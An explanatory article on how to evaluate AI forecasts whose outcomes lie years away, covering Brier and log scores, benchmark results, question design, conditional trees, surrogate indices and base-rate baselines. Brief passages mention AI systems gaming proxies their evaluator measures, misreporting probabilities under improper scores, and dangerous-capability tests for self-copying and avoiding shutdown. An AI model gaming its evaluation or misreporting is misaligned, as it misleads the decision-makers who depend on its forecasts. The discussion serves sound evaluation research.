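# Evaluating AI predictions whose outcomes will not be observed for years

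## What can be scored before the outcome is known

Forecast evaluation measures how good a prediction was. It ordinarily requires a prediction written down in advance and a record of what then happened. Weather services have worked this way for decades because they can check a one-day forecast the next day. The method is harder to use when the event is ten or fifty years away, because someone who has to decide now whether to rely on a forecast for 2036 cannot wait until then to learn whether the forecaster was any good.

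AI systems have made the problem more pressing. They can cheaply produce any number of forecasts on almost any subject, and for events a few weeks or months away, the best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. But much of what governments and companies want them to forecast, such as war, climate and large building projects, unfolds over much longer periods.

### Forecasts, projections and plans

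Suppose an AI system answers three requests in December 2026. It tells a foreign ministry there is a 12% chance that at least one more country will test a nuclear weapon by the end of 2036. For a climate office, it projects 0.30 °C of warming over a decade if the heating effect of greenhouse gases rises by 0.5 watts per square metre. It gives a transport department a plan for a railway line costing £2.0 billion.

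The nuclear answer is a forecast, a probability that an event will happen. The outcome is what actually happens. The resolution is the moment the question gets its official answer, together with the rule for deciding that answer. The horizon is the time between the forecast and the resolution, here about ten years.

The warming figure is a conditional projection, a statement of what will follow if stated assumptions hold. Suppose the heating effect actually rises by 0.8 watts and the world warms by 0.45 °C. The projection of 0.30 °C has not clearly failed, because the system did not predict how fast the heating effect would rise. Simply comparing 0.30 with 0.45 would score the system on that rate as well.

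The railway plan is even harder to score. Its £2.0 billion figure is partly a forecast, but the final cost will depend on what the project's managers do after reading the plan. If the department rejects the plan, there will be no final cost. Even if the line is built on budget, that won't show the plan was good, because nobody will have built the route that wasn't chosen for comparison.

### Turning a probability into a score

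The best-developed tools are for forecasts. The most common is the Brier score, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, define as the squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A 12% forecast that a new country will test a weapon scores 0.12² = 0.0144 if none does and 0.88² = 0.7744 if one does.

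The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Lower is again better. Here are both scores for the 12% forecast, next to two rival answers to the same question:

| Forecast | Brier, no test | Brier, test | Log, no test | Log, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
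| 12% | 0.0144 | 0.7744 | 0.128 | 2.120 |
| 30% | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.357 | 1.204 |

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best, in expectation, by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the event really has probability q and the forecaster reports f, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on f, so the only way to lower the expected score is to move f closer to q. The absolute difference, |f − o|, lacks this property. If the true probability is 12%, its expected value is 0.12 + 0.76f, which is lowest at f = 0. Training an AI system on that score would teach it to report a 12% risk of a nuclear test as zero.

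Of the two proper scores, the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a test does occur, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score about a quarter worse than one who said 12%, but a logarithmic score more than twice as bad. At 0%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. This is a reason to prefer the logarithmic score for rare disasters, but it also means that one overconfident answer can outweigh a hundred sensible ones in the average.

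Under either score, a single event is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose the true probability is 30%, as one forecaster said. There is still a 70% chance that no test occurs, in which case the 12% forecast gets the better score. A test in 2031 wouldn't refute the 12% forecast either, since events with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight.

An evaluator with many forecasts can check their calibration, meaning whether events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Of 100 independent events at 12%, about 12 should happen, though luck alone could easily produce 6 or 18. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Metaculus is a forecasting website that runs contests between people and AI systems. In the tournament behind its *FutureEval Spring Results*, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. A program that answered 33% every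 time would have been perfectly calibrated without telling likely events from unlikely ones. Its Brier score would have been about 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

That is why evaluators also compare a forecaster with a baseline, a simple forecast made by a fixed rule. The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

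A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one that matches the baseline gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number. The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If no test occurs, the same 12% forecast scores 0.94 against a baseline of 50% and −0.44 against a baseline of 10%.

### How many questions it takes

Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, so it is hard to tell how quickly scores identify the better forecaster. Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* avoids this problem by using a simulation. Each of its 1,000 runs drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, then an outcome for each. A perfect forecaster reported the true probabilities. The others reported them with random error added to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, reporting 99.5% instead of 94.5% is a much bigger error than reporting 55% instead of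 50%.

The worst of these forecasters missed the true probability by 12.5 percentage points on average, according to *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a later post on testing forecasting bots. That is a large error, yet the perfect forecaster beat this forecaster in only about 92% of 50-question tournaments. A forecaster with half as much noise, off by 6.5 points on average, beat the perfect one in about 24% of them.

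Winning is weak evidence of greater skill, since one of two equally good forecasters would also have to win. An evaluator needs a gap too large to attribute to luck, which takes many questions. Metaculus found that even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill reached statistical significance at the usual 5% level less than half the time. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* estimates that an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 200 questions.

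Chance makes up most of any score. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster had an average Brier score of 0.167 and the worst had 0.196. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so even perfect knowledge of the probabilities removes only a third of the error. The rest is luck that no forecaster can remove, and it is much larger than the 0.029 difference between the best and worst forecasters. A reader's comment on Metaculus' post gives an example that can be checked with a binomial calculator. If each event has a 45% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 55% will sometimes score better than one who correctly says 45%. This happens about 24% of the time over 51 events and about 8% of the time over 201 events.

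All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but real ones often aren't. In a set of two hundred forecasts about nuclear programmes over the next decade, one war or treaty could change the outcomes of dozens together, so the set would amount to fewer than two hundred separate trials.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe the usual way to find good forecasters when resources allow: start with thousands of people, pose 100 or more questions that resolve in the following six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. They point out that this method doesn't work for tournaments whose questions take many years to resolve. If an evaluator put 200 ten-year questions to the imaginary AI system, the results would not be available until the end of 2036, when its developer would presumably have replaced the system many times.

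### AI forecasters over weeks and months

Evidence on AI forecasting comes mostly from questions that resolve soon, because there are many of them. AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with a proven record of being among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are made by applying templates to regularly updated figures, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. When Karger and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, superforecasters outperformed the best language model (p < 0.001). The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, estimated the remaining gap at 0.017 Brier points, or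 roughly a year of progress, and extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026 (interval January 2026 to November 2027).

In July 2026, a little earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

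The Forecasting Research Institute notes serious limits to its comparison of superforecasters with AI systems. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical extrapolation that connects them to today's systems becomes less reliable with time. The original superforecasters and the newest models answered no questions in common, so the comparison depends on scores that the institute adjusts for the difficulty of each question set. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the institute interprets the results more as parity than as a win for AI. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

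Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, thinks even the claim of parity is too strong. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human baseline was collected in July 2024 from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment also objects that "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counts as a market question even though a climate database settles it, and it would prefer questions that decision-makers bring. It also suspects that top systems may largely be repeating market prices. A separate critique, *The copier line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they were shown.

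The complaint about the baseline is a fair one against ForecastBench. It has much less force against FutureEval, Metaculus' series of contests between AI bots and a paid team of ten expert forecasters known as Pros. The Pros there are forecasting now, on the same questions as the bots. In the spring 2026 season they had three days per question, could see one another's forecasts and could talk them over, while Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. (The bots did answer in the last hour and a half of that window, so they may have had slightly fresher news.)

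*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The score for a question that resolves Yes is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), so zero means a draw. If the Pros gave 50% to what happened, a deficit of 0.26 corresponds to the bots giving it 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20.03 points, which corresponds to about 41% against the Pros' 50%. Good Judgment's article cites Metaculus as finding its Pros ahead "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, which was true of most earlier seasons but no longer is.

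Bots and Pros may still differ in skill even when their scores are statistically indistinguishable. In spring 2026 the bots trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, and Metaculus warned against calling that a tie. Based on its own simulation, 99 questions would often be too few to detect a real difference. Individual Pros can also still beat every bot. Wilson notes that four of the ten did so in the summer season, down from nine in the spring.

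Other observers now agree. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier judgment that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. At the time, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest. (De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.) Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. But Alexander adds that AI did significantly worse in a test about a year earlier on conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", and that nobody has yet shown the gap has closed. The imaginary system's warming projection is closer to a conditional question than to anything in the tournaments.

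AI seems to be about as good as the best humans at forecasting ordinary questions over weeks or months. The present data are insufficient to tell whether it is slightly ahead or slightly behind, but that is probably not the most important uncertainty for someone with a ten-year forecast.

### How short the scored horizons are

A new system enters ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically about 10 days after it submits its forecasts. It enters the main leaderboard after 50 days. The nuclear forecast's horizon is more than seventy times as long as that 50-day wait. FutureEval's spring season opened in January 2026. Its questions were about events that would resolve by May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, so none could have run for more than five months.

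Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to collect forecasts on each dataset question at eight horizons: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years. Three-year forecasts from the July 2024 round cannot be scored until July 2027, and ten-year ones until 2034. The systems that matched superforecasters in 2026 have no record beyond a few months.

An evaluator who needs a judgment sooner has to put something else in the place of the missing outcome. The available substitutes are these:

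- Write the long-range question so that parts of it resolve early, for instance by also asking about steps that a country would take before a nuclear test.
- Compare the forecast with a baseline built from past frequencies and trends.
- Score a conditional projection by putting in the conditions that actually occurred, then comparing its result with what followed.
- Correct a plan's estimates by the recorded overruns of similar finished projects.
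- Check that the system's answers are consistent with one another, and grade the reasoning behind them. A test by 2036 cannot be less likely than a test by 2031.
- Score the forecast against other people's forecasts, or against later and better-informed ones.
- Run a backtest, in which the system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened.
- Treat accuracy on short questions as a guide to accuracy on long ones, as far as the evidence on longer horizons allows.

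## Writing long-range questions so that parts of them resolve early

In January 2037, someone will have to decide whether the imaginary system's nuclear forecast came true. That person probably won't have helped write the question, and won't be able to ask the long-retired system to clarify its forecast. A question with a ten-year horizon therefore needs more careful preparation than one about next month. That preparation also lets an evaluator score some of the forecast sooner.

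### Settling the terms in advance

A question about whether another country will test a nuclear weapon by the end of 2036 should specify whether a suspected test counts. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that looked like a nuclear explosion, and no government has ever admitted to causing it. If that happened again in 2033, two honest judges could disagree about the answer. The question should also list the eight countries that have already tested openly, so that nobody argues later about which countries count as new.

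The question then needs a data source, such as the published findings of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of sensors for detecting explosions. Ten years is long enough for an organization to close, lose its funding or stop publishing, so the question also needs a second source and a rule for when to use it. Whoever writes the question should also specify who will decide the outcome if both sources fail.

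*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study of how to choose good questions, includes a question about whether the philosopher Joe Carlsmith will say by 2030, with at least 90% confidence, that a certain kind of advanced AI exists. If Carlsmith is unavailable, a panel of experts decides instead. The panel is nominated by people who were researchers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2022, so later hiring can't change who picks it. With a human judge, however, the forecaster has to predict the judge's opinion as well as the event.

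Their question writers also imagined cases in which a question would resolve contrary to its intent. A country could build nuclear weapons without any acknowledged test, as South Africa did. The question about nuclear testing would then resolve No, though a foreign ministry would presumably want to count it as a Yes.

The evaluator should also keep a dated copy of the question's wording, the probability, the version of the system and the instructions it received. Ideally, a third party should hold this copy, because a developer with a commercial interest in the result could otherwise keep only the forecasts that turned out well.

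### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser examined forecasts made without such precautions in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He searched for past evaluations, collected old forecasts and commissioned a new study, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

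Many of the forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The internet roughly fits that description, but the date when the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

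Other forecasts were precise, but there were no good data to check them against. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, the study found figures for other years but not for 2000.

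Even good data don't always show whether a forecast was good. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. To judge that forecast, we would need to know how confident the forecaster was and how close a simple extension of the trend would have come. Muehlhauser found that forecasters rarely gave probabilities and that comparisons with a baseline were usually impossible. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever went back to check the results.

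An AI system will give a probability whenever someone asks, and its answers are easy to store. Vague wording and lost sources are harder to avoid, because someone has to anticipate what might go wrong with each question.

### Writing and resolving questions automatically

AI can do some of that work too. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built at the company FutureSearch. It starts from a "seed", such as a news article. An AI agent with web access turns each seed into up to seven rough questions, and another agent adds precise criteria. Further agents then grade each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI will be able to find the answer. The pipeline keeps only questions with the top grade on all three, then removes duplicates. In autumn 2025, it generated 14,073 questions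 from 2,500 seeds and kept 1,499. The questions were meant to resolve between mid-October and the end of December.

In January 2026, three copies of one model looked up the answers, and a different model decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. To estimate the error rate, a human forecaster carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The system had made four mistakes on these: it gave two wrong answers and answered two questions that it should have annulled (thrown out as unanswerable).

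From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolves 4.9% of questions wrongly (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). They estimate that 3.9% need annulling (1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rated 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The human forecaster annulled three of the 100 questions for lack of data. In two cases, the permitted sources didn't publish the figure needed to resolve the question. In the third, a US government shutdown had halted data collection. These questions had horizons of about three months at most. One interrupted source in 100 is far too few to estimate a rate, but if 1% of sources failed permanently each quarter, a third would be gone after ten years.

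The three copies of the main model would have annulled no questions. Bosse and colleagues found that the model tends to accept search results without checking whether the question permits the source. This did little harm over three months but could be serious over ten years, because such a model would confidently answer questions whose sources had disappeared.

### Scoring the years already ruled out

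An evaluator can get a score every year by asking when the test will happen, instead of whether it will happen by the end of 2036. Suppose the system gives 1.2% to each year from 2027 to 2036, which adds up to its original 12%, and 88% to "later or never". Each year that passes without a test rules out another 1.2% of the probability.

Write T for the correct answer and t for the last year that has already passed. If there has been no test by the end of t, the probability that the system gave to the correct answer is a product:

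P(T) = P(later than t) × P(T, given later than t)

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

Final log score = −ln P(later than t) − ln P(T, given later than t)

A probability is never more than 1, so the last part, −ln P(T, given later than t), is never negative. The part before it is therefore a floor on the final score, where lower is better. If no new country has tested by the end of 2031, the system's floor is −ln 0.94 = 0.062. If none has tested by the end of 2036, its score is final at −ln 0.88 = 0.128, the same as for the yes-or-no question.

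Here is the system next to the two rival forecasts from earlier, if each rival also spreads its probability evenly over the ten years:

| Chance of a test by 2036 | Chance in each year | Floor if no test by end of 2031 | Final score if the first test is in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.005 | 6.908 |
| 12% | 1.2% | 0.062 | 4.423 |
| 30% | 3.0% | 0.163 | 3.507 |

After five years without the event, the 12% forecaster, who gave the lowest probability, is only slightly ahead. That forecaster gave a 94% chance that the event would not happen in those years, and the 30% forecaster gave 85%. An evaluator who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give the 12% forecaster only about a 53% chance of being right. For a rare event, partial scoring therefore mainly counts against forecasters who expected it very soon.

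The evaluator must also include the questions that ended early because a test occurred. Otherwise a forecaster could get a perfect floor on every question by answering "later or never".

Partial scoring works better on quantities that accumulate. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* gives the example of a model that predicts on 1 September that there will be 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If there are 10,000 in September alone, the forecast was almost certainly too low. Spending on the imaginary railway accumulates in the same way. Suppose the system gave a 60% chance that the line would cost less than £2.2 billion, and the department has now spent that much with track still to lay. The floor is already −ln 0.4 = 0.916. (This works for a forecast divided into years or cost ranges. The floor may not hold for a continuous probability density, which can exceed 1.) The post also warns that only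 a small fraction of questions have suitable interim results, and that someone generally has to define them for each question individually.

### Near-term questions that would change the distant forecast

Early evidence on a rare event can also come from the steps that lead up to it. A country preparing a nuclear test might first leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, expel inspectors or enrich uranium to weapons grade. The evaluator could write a near-term question about any of these steps and has to choose which to use.

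McCaslin and colleagues rank such questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change the distant forecast. Call the near-term event C and the distant outcome U. The value of information is

P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability p has moved from an old one q:

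KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The result is the improvement in log score on U that the forecaster expects from learning whether C happened.

Suppose the system assigns a 10% chance to another country leaving the treaty by the end of 2029, and its forecast for U would rise from 12% to 40% if that happened. To be consistent, it must lower the forecast to 8.9% if no country leaves. The treaty question's value of information is 0.030, about 8% of the maximum of 0.367, which is the value of learning the answer to U. An announced date for a test might raise the forecast to 90%, but if the system gives such an announcement only a 0.5% chance by 2029, a question about it captures only about 2% of the maximum.

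The researchers tried the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each, mostly asking for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially raise the interviewee's estimate of the risk. They wrote 75 questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how each would change their estimate of the extinction risk. The resulting "conditional tree" is a chain of events, each of which alters the probability of the final one.

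McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

Despite the ninefold difference, the values were still small. The best question that resolves by 2030 was whether AI systems will do such things as freeze the assets or block the votes of a sizeable share of some country's population. It captured 3.6% of the maximum value, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

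These figures also depend on what eight people said would change their minds, sometimes after thinking for a minute or less. They may not react to the events as they expect to, and the events may not be good evidence about extinction. The researchers suggest checking whether the eight react as they expected when questions begin to resolve in 2030. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can forecast extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and extinction conditional on each of them. The series ends in July 2100.

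In a follow-up to its 2022 tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for similar questions. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks in spring 2023, they discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. They also searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. The institute reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a journal version appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

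The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants on both sides didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of participants, one from each group, were 22.7 percentage points apart and expected to be 21.5 points apart on average once they knew the answer. Learning the answer would therefore remove only about 5% of their disagreement.

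A forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who gives a disaster a 0.1% chance therefore can't consistently see more than a one-in-ten chance of learning something that would raise the figure to 1%. This is partly why it is hard to find early-resolving questions that are likely to change a very low forecast much, whether the forecast comes from a person or an AI system.

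The two groups also wanted different evidence. The questions most informative to the skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while those most informative to the concerned group tended to be about research on keeping AI systems under control. Most of the questions will resolve in 2030 and show which group forecast the years until then more accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much more anyone should trust that group's forecast for 2100 as a result.

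### Combining early results in a surrogate index

In conditional trees, the link between an early event and a later one is someone's opinion. With records of many past cases, an evaluator can estimate the link statistically. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Surrogate Index* to estimate the long-term effects of policies. They use "surrogate" to mean a proxy outcome, an early result that stands in for a later one.

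The method suits advice that an AI gives to many people, rather than a plan for a single railway. Suppose an employment agency gives a random half of its clients job-search plans written by an AI, and wants to know how these will affect their employment over nine years. In its own trial, it knows who received an AI plan and how everyone fared in the first 18 months. It also has older records of other jobseekers, covering both the first 18 months and the full nine years. It uses the older records to work out how early results predict later ones, applies that prediction to everyone in the trial, and compares the averages of the two groups. In the simplest version, with early employment and early earnings as the proxies,

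Long-term effect = a × (effect on early employment) + b × (effect on early earnings)

where a and b are regression weights from the older records.

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that once the agency knows a client's early results and background, also knowing whether the client received an AI plan would not improve its prediction of the long-term outcome. This fails if the plans push people into dead-end jobs that look fine for the first 18 months, or if an unmeasured trait, such as health, affects both early and late results. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for the second problem.

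The method also assumes that early results predict later ones in the same way in both data sets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers can't test these assumptions with the two data sets, because the sets don't record both the type of plan and the nine-year outcome for any client.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomized trial of a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, which began in the late 1980s and had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and estimated them with the help of records from three other sites. The programme had raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The surrogate index gave an estimate of 6.1 points from the first six quarters of data. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would continue gave 11.7 points,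 which was far too high because the benefit faded.

This is a good result, but it took nine years of data to learn that six quarters were enough. The index estimate was 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 4.2 with three. The comparability assumption also failed its test. Employment averaged about one percentage point lower among people in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early results and background. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4, so they don't show that the programme helped. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of proxies that have matched long-term results in several studies, which would make the surrogacy assumption easier to defend.

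*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success for the index. From the second month on, its estimates of an effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the effect later observed. Policies chosen by their effect on raw revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the existing policy.

A proxy that usually predicts an outcome well can still be wrong about whether a particular change will raise or lower it. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advertisement. If people who click on ordinary advertisements buy more, clicks are a good predictor of sales. But a misleading advertisement can attract many clicks without making anyone want the product. If it also annoys existing customers, the extra clicks might predict 100 more sales while the company loses 50. Adding time spent on the website as a second proxy would help, since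 misled visitors probably leave quickly.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected cases from online platforms, drawing on a workshop with 26 experts. Facebook removed some quality rules from its post ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, and viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

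The experts mostly agreed that such reversals are rare. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision suggested by two weeks of data matched the one suggested by two months in 95% of cases. This suggests that reversals within two months are uncommon, but it can't rule out reversals that take a year or more. Sigerson and colleagues also describe a 21-month advertising trial at the music service Pandora, where estimates of long-term effects from observational data alone sometimes got even the direction wrong.

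Most of the known reversals come from changes that trade quality or customers' goodwill for quick gains. An AI system with information about which early results its evaluator will measure may well produce such plans, so proxies are probably less reliable for judging its plans than they have been for ordinary product changes.

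## Building a baseline from past frequencies and trends

The record of past nuclear tests gives a rough probability that another country will test by 2036. An evaluator can calculate this probability on the day of the forecast and compare it with the system's 12%. If the two are far apart, the system should explain why the next ten years will differ from the past. The historical probability can later serve as the baseline in the system's skill score.

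### Four simple forecasts

The simplest baseline, "no change", assumes that whatever is true today will still be true at resolution. For a quantity, the forecast is the latest figure. For the nuclear question, it is a probability just above zero, because a forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring if a test occurred. This baseline suits short horizons and things that rarely change, such as national borders.

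A base rate suits events that have happened many times under similar conditions. If 6 of a country's last 20 governments fell before the end of their term, the base rate for the next one is 30%. An evaluator can use the recorded cost overruns of finished railways in the same way to judge the imaginary system's £2.0 billion estimate.

Trend extrapolation extends a recent change into the future. If a town has gained 300 people a year for a decade, the forecast is 3,000 more in ten years. For something that grows by a steady percentage, the evaluator extends the trend in its logarithm, so a quantity that doubled in the last five years is forecast to double again in the next five. To turn the trend into a probability, the evaluator applies the same rule at many past dates, records how far each forecast missed over the same horizon, and calculates what share of those errors, added to the current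 forecast, would put the result past the question's threshold. This works best for quantities with a long and steady record.

The fourth baseline is a market price. If a prediction market contract pays £1 when an event happens, a price of 12p corresponds to a probability of roughly 12%. The price can reflect news that is missing from historical tables. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes a study of about one million resolved contracts and questions from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, but closer analysis found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

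Prediction market prices are less trustworthy when a question resolves in ten years, because traders have to tie up their money until then. Suppose a trader is sure that the chance of a new nuclear test is 12%, and the market price is 25p. The trader could bet against a test by paying 75p for a contract that pays £1 if none occurs. The expected gain is 17% over ten years, but a bond paying 4% a year would return 48%. If the market pays no interest on stakes, this trader has no reason to bet against a test until the price rises above about 41p, or to bet on one until it falls below about 8p, so any price in between can persist. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reviews research that found this "no-trade region" pulls prices towards 50% as resolution gets further away. For the nuclear question, a base rate is probably the better choice.

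### How often countries have begun testing

Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons: the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960), China (1964), India (1974), Pakistan (1998) and North Korea (2006).

No new country appears to have tested a nuclear weapon in 2026. In September, *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) named North Korea as the most recent country to begin testing. The year's news about testing concerned countries that had already tested. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia had threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. On 1 October, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an American experiment meant to help detect tests that China is alleged to be conducting in secret.

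To turn these dates into a probability, the evaluator can treat first tests as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per year. If λ were known, the chance of no event in the next T years would be e^(−λT). Since it isn't known, the evaluator starts with a prior, a set of weights on the possible values of λ before looking at the record. A standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives each λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ. After k events in n years, the weights become proportional to

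λ^(k − ½) × e^(−λn)

Averaging e^(−λT) over these weights gives the chance of no event, (n/(n + T))^(k + ½). The baseline is therefore

P(at least one event in T years) = 1 − (n/(n + T))^(k + ½)

The ½ comes from the prior and matters most when no events have occurred yet. Without it, dividing events by years would give a rate of zero and a forecast of 0%.

Three countries have begun testing in the 57 years since the start of 1970. For the ten years to the end of 2036, the formula gives 1 − (57/67)^3.5, or 43%. The answer changes a great deal with the starting year:

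| Years counted | First tests | Chance of another by end of 2036 | The 12% forecast is expected to win if the true chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–2026 (82 years) | 8 | 62% | 37% |
| 1970–2026 (57 years) | 3 | 43% | 27.5% |
| 2007–2026 (20 years) | 0 | 18% | 15% |

The last column follows from the expected Brier score, which is better for whichever forecast is closer to the true probability. The midpoint between 12% and 43% is 27.5%, so the system's forecast beats the 43% baseline only if the true probability is below 27.5%. The threshold is about 25% with the logarithmic score. The system's skill score against this baseline will be 0.92 if no country has tested and −1.4 if one has.

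Converting the forecasts into rates can help. A 12% chance over ten years corresponds to a new country beginning to test about once every 78 years. Since 1970, one has begun about every 19 years. That record contains only three events, so it gives a wide 90% range for the ten-year chance, roughly 17% to 71%, but the system's 12% is still below it. There may be good reasons to forecast an unusually quiet decade, and an evaluator should ask the system for them.

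People often make mistakes converting between yearly and long-run risks. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Some people add up the yearly figures and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%.

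### Which past cases to count

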